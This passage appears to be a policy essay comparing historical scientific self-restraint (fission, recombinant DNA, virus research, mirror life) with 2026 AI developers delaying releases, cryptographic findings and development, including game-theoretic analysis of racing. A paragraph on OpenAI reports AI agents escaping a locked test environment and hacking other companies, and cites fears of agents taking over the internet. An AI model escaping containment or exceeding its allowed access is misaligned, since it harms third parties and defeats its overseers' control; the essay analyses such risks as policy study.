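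Szilard wanted to keep fission secret from Germany, but secrecy would not help with mirror life. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that the materials and skills are too widespread to hide, and that a strategy limited to allies could provoke the competition it is meant to prevent. The paper therefore recommends openness and early talks with China. The immunologist Ruslan Medzhitov, a co-author of the warning about mirror life, told AAI (2025), the American immunologists' association, that "everyone needs to agree on how to proceed", because an accidental escape could devastate the world.

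### Reversibility, rivals and alternatives

The table compares what scientists held back and who did not join them.

| Case | What they held back | For how long | Who carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | Publication of results | A few weeks in 1939, then until after the war | The Paris team in 1939, and later the German project with its own results |
| Recombinant DNA | Two kinds of experiment | Seven months, then years of strict rules | The Soviet weapons programme |
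| Enhanced viruses | Two papers, then experiments | Half a year for the papers; pauses of one and three years, and another since May 2025 | Laboratories with other funding, and projects outside the definitions |
| Mirror life | Creation of a living cell | Since 2024, with no end date | Nobody known |

The case for waiting depends partly on what people could undo. Physicists could not withdraw the French paper once others had read it, but could publish the carbon figure after the war. Biologists could destroy most bacteria in a laboratory, but not a virus or mirror bacterium that had begun to spread outside it. The restraints were easier to reverse. Scientists ended the pauses of 1974 and 2012 on their own authority, and NIH relaxed its guidelines when the evidence improved. Government pauses ended more slowly because agencies first had to write and adopt new rules.

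Having few rivals helped only when they knew and trusted one another. In 1939 a pact between two teams could have delayed an important result, but the attempt failed. Szilard had begun by writing a private letter, in which he said that a cable might follow. Joliot-Curie's colleagues later said that they would have taken a proposal from Fermi or Bohr more seriously. In 1974 many more laboratories could do the work, but the leaders of the field made a joint public request for a pause and promised a meeting to decide what came next.

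It also matters whether a rival would gain by going ahead. The first country to build an atomic bomb could use it against its enemies, whereas releasing mirror bacteria would endanger a country's own people. Sandberg argues that bans on human reproductive cloning have succeeded because few people want it. Few people want mirror life now either, although the prospect of cheaper drugs could increase demand for the technologies that lead to it.

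Restraint gives up less when people can get the same benefits in another way. Evans (2018) argues in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy* that US rules on dangerous viruses define the alternatives too narrowly. The rules consider only safer experiments that could answer the same scientific question, but a different experiment might serve the same purpose, such as protecting people from a pandemic. For example, if the aim is to prepare for bird flu, work on a vaccine against many strains might save as many lives as finding out which mutations make one strain spread. But a vaccine would not help officials identify which wild viruses to watch, so it would replace only part of the benefit.

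### What would have happened without the delay

Historians can find out what Szilard withheld, but they cannot test what would have happened if the carbon measurement had been published in 1940. The German project might have built a reactor, or it might still have chosen heavy water. The records are consistent with both accounts because they show what German officials decided with the information they had, and give only limited evidence of what they would have done with more.

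The recombinant DNA experiments that Berg and his colleagues postponed in 1974 would probably have done no harm, since recombinant bacteria turned out to be much safer than people had feared. The pause could still have been the right decision, because that depended on how likely harm seemed at the time. If the harm would have been 50 times as large as the benefit lost in seven months, and the precautions agreed at Asilomar would have prevented it, the pause was worthwhile as long as the harm seemed more than 2% likely.

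Nobody knows whether the experiments that the US pauses stopped would have led to an accident, a better vaccine or neither. The pauses affected so few projects that even fairly risky research would probably have caused no disaster in three years.

The four cases are also unlikely to be typical. Historians know about them because famous scientists argued about them in letters, journals and public meetings. Researchers who quietly drop a dangerous idea or successfully keep it secret leave little evidence. The record may therefore underrepresent restraint that worked without a dispute. It may also omit proposals for delay that colleagues ignored and nobody wrote down.

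The mirror life case avoids some of these problems, because observers can record who agrees to what while the outcome is still unknown. But they won't be able to judge the result for a long time. If nobody has built a mirror bacterium by 2035, that will be only weak evidence that the warning worked, since the scientists who issued it did not expect anyone to be able to build one much before then.

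## When AI developers hold back their own technology

AI companies face a harder choice than the biologists who stopped their own experiments, because holding back a product costs them sales and their rivals are building similar products. Even so, several have delayed part of their technology since April 2026, mostly by postponing its release while continuing to develop it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

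On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not put it on general sale. Anthropic said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

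Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to a group of organisations that could fix such flaws. According to WaveSpeedAI, the group included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also published a 244-page account of the model's abilities. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never done this for a model it was not selling.

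Anthropic said from the start that it hoped to release models of this class eventually. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had therefore delayed public release but not development, and had let defenders adopt the technology first. This resembles the brief pause before deployment that Bostrom recommends, although he had a far more powerful system in mind.

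Some people doubted the stated motive. InfoQ (2026) describes an online discussion about whether the warnings were marketing. Commenters recalled GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019 but at first withheld as too dangerous. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review by the research group Epoch AI, found a less clear practical gain in finding flaws but a real jump in the ability to exploit them, about seven months ahead of the trend, so the danger was not just hype. If rivals were on the trend, Anthropic used less than a third of that lead to give defenders a head start, though the safeguards in Fable 5 may have kept the most dangerous abilities from the public for longer.

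OpenAI took a narrower approach in September, planning to release its Astra model broadly but limit the strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A company gives up less by delaying one dangerous capability than by delaying the whole model, but the restriction has to hold up against users who try to get around it.

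### Weaknesses in encryption

Encryption protects payments and private messages with mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other works on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them gave attackers little help.

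In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They said they saw no immediate threat to the public but were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

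In early December the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, had also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. Under the reported request, only a small team that coordinated with the agency would do any further work. As of 4 December, neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the request (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The joint statement the next day announced no pause.

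On 6 December, VandeHei reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Google had made similar but less progress. VandeHei also reported that the government had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without telling the public. Some apparently voluntary restraint may therefore be a response to official pressure.

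The companies have delayed the release of their methods. Nobody outside them and the government seems to know whether they have delayed the development of attacks. Researchers can keep their results secret and carry on working, as physicists did with their fission papers in 1940.

Meanwhile, the companies and the government want people to adopt post-quantum cryptography sooner for protection. The weaknesses do not affect the US standards for this technology, which relies on different mathematics and is meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their systems to it over several years, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), had argued in July that this was the best time for AI to get good at finding weaknesses, because the world was already replacing its old algorithms.

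The methods need to stay secret only until most systems have switched to encryption that resists them. Even a successful delay would not protect everything, because a spy agency can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once it has an attack.

### Goldwasser's case against slowing research

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, because people need time to assess it and respond, but opposes slowing the research itself. People trust a cryptographic system because it has survived many attempts to break it, so less research would leave them relying on less thoroughly tested systems. Goldwasser, a cryptographer, also argues that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption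 products.

The findings support her second point. If two companies found weaknesses separately, others with similar models can probably do the same. The public statement may even help them, since it shows that a search is likely to succeed.

Her argument is weaker against the fear, which VandeHei attributes to intelligence officials, that China could steal the work. China cannot steal an attack that a company has not developed. Defenders also have reason enough to replace a system once they know it is weak, whereas an attacker needs a method that works. It would be consistent for a company to keep looking for weaknesses without developing them into practical attacks, although defenders would then know less about how urgently they had to act.

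### Proposals to slow development

The proposals made in 2026 go further than these cases because they concern development. In June, Anthropic asked AI companies, including itself, to prepare to slow down together if models began building their own successors, according to *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools would be for use if a slowdown became necessary. In the terms of the first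 section, the signatories wanted to create an option; they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that this groundwork has to come early, because companies and governments that wait until they need to coordinate will be unable to, or will have to use much worse methods.

OpenAI had just paused some development because of a more immediate problem, which it revealed in July. Its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the incident had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

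In September, Anthropic's chief executive gave that incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared that a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn a great deal from present models, and he believed that even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

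Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree to limit the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI improves itself. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

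Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of this wait as an experiment, and Amodei said the wait could become longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

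### How much time a waiting period gains

The six-week postponement delays development directly. The 14-day wait delays only one kind of adoption within the company. Anthropic promised not to use the new model during those 14 days for research on improving later models, but the promise doesn't prevent it from selling the model.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

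Suppose each new model lets a company do research 1.5 times as fast as the last. If the company waits 60 days before using a new model, it still does as much research as the new model would have helped it do in 40 days, so it loses 20 days. Six such waits would add up to a delay of 120 days. If each model instead made research ten times as fast, each wait would delay the company by 54 days. A waiting period therefore slows progress most when a new model is a large improvement, which is when Amodei most wants a way to slow down, but the delay is never longer than the waiting period.

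In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when the only safe course is to stop. He supposes that six more generations of models separate self-improving AI from the most dangerous capabilities. One such wait per generation would gain only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each wait.

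Four months could still be useful if safety research is productive. At the rate in Gan's main example, four months of research would remove about 30% of the later hazard, but at a quarter of that rate it would remove 8%. Waiting 14 or 60 days would not provide the extra year or two on which Amodei bases his case.

### How long restraint has lasted

| What developers hold back | Where the delay acts | Length |
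|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Release to the public | Nine weeks, until a model of the same class |
| Methods for attacking encryption | Release | Months so far, with no announced end |
| Training of Anthropic's next model | Development | At least six weeks |
| Use of a new model to improve the next | Adoption inside the company | 14 days at Anthropic; 60 to 90 proposed in law |

The voluntary delays with a known length are all shorter than three months. Companies may keep attacks on encryption secret the longest, partly because they lose few sales by doing so. Withholding a whole model is expensive, and the advantage fades as competitors catch up. But the record covers only eight months, and it doesn't show how long Anthropic could have withheld Mythos. The company released a similar model once it thought its safeguards were good enough, not because a rival forced it to.

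### Whether rivals would stop

The usual objection to longer delays is that rivals would not join in. Axios describes the companies as facing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by going ahead whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone slow down. The problem is worse when rivals can build the same technology, because a company that stops alone may delay it very little.

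Whether the companies face such a dilemma depends on how much they stand to lose. Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 10. A company that races alone wins it all, and otherwise they share it equally. The chance of a catastrophe is zero if both slow down, 20% if one races and 30% if both race. The table shows each company's expected payoff.

| Loss to each company in a catastrophe | Both slow down | It races alone | It slows down alone | Both race | Its best choice |
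|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 8 | −2 | 2 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 40 | 5 | 2 | −8 | −7 | Do the same as the rival |
| 60 | 5 | −2 | −12 | −13 | Slow down, whatever the rival does |

Only the first row is a prisoner's dilemma. In the second row, each company would slow down if it trusted the other to do so, and the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes could give them a reason for that trust. In the third row, a selfish company would stop even if the other continued.

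Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argues similarly in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that nobody gains by building advanced AI first if it is likely to kill everyone, including its makers. She also argues that people too readily assume a slowdown is impossible, since societies have often held back valuable technologies without a world government to enforce the decision. For example, US regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about half a million people a year. This is good evidence that a long delay is feasible, but it is also a warning that a delay can lead to many deaths.

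But companies disagree about the danger. A company that expects a small loss will think the first row applies and will race, even if its rival thinks the third row applies.

Scott Alexander's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023) questions whether AI development is a race. The inventors of electrical technology and cars grew rich, but other countries soon had the same technology and the balance of power hardly changed. If AI is similar, a country would lose little by getting it slightly late. Alexander's main exception is AI that improves itself so quickly that a small lead becomes overwhelming. Even then, a country would not win by being first with an unsafe system, because it would also have to keep control of it.

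This is a good answer to people who treat any delay as a defeat. It is less convincing for encryption and hacking, where an attacker a few months ahead of the defenders could do lasting damage. The exception is also the case that worries Amodei, who thinks AI has already begun to improve itself.

Amodei would respond to competition from China by continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips while seeking an agreement on safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has other ways to slow China down and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. But the size of the lead limits how long those precautions can last. If the lead is six months, a four-month delay would use up most of it, and theft could eliminate the rest.

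### Rules that suit the leaders

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules for their own benefit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had raised a related concern about the September essay. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and asks whether the industry should police itself.

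The concern that a coordinated delay would favor leading companies is reasonable. If every company waits 60 days, the leader stays ahead and also gets a break from competitive pressure. Amodei himself presents coordination as a way for companies to slow down without losing their commercial advantage. Testing and audits can also burden small companies more than large ones.

However, a rule that applied only to the most capable models would mainly restrict the leading developers and let others catch up. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and opposes shielding companies from lawsuits merely because they comply. A company seeking only to protect itself would be unlikely to take either position. Karpf's objection gives no reason to rule out a wait, and the best response is to have someone other than Anthropic decide how long it should be.

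### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should concentrate on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, rather than on keeping powerful AI in a few hands. In their view, restrictions are hard to enforce as knowledge spreads and computing gets cheaper. Restrictions can also make society fragile, because everyone then depends on a few companies and a single leak may defeat the policy.

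Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences near where the harm would occur. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show a model whether the user wants to sell shoes or steal passwords, but an email filter can catch a fraudulent message whoever wrote it. These defences also work against rivals and criminals who would ignore a pause.

In the 2026 cases, delay mostly helped resilience. Anthropic held back Mythos so that others could repair software, and the companies are withholding attacks on encryption while people replace it. But delay can also hinder resilience. When Anthropic restricted Mythos, some of the world's largest companies got access, while a hospital that wanted to test its own systems had to wait. The hospital benefited from the repairs only when it installed them.

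Resilience also takes time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through society over decades, which would leave plenty of time to adapt. But in August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). If the companies are right, even a nine-week delay would be a useful share of that time. Resilience also works only if someone is still able to recover after the harm. A hospital can restore its records from a backup, but there may be no such remedy if people permanently lose control of an AI system.
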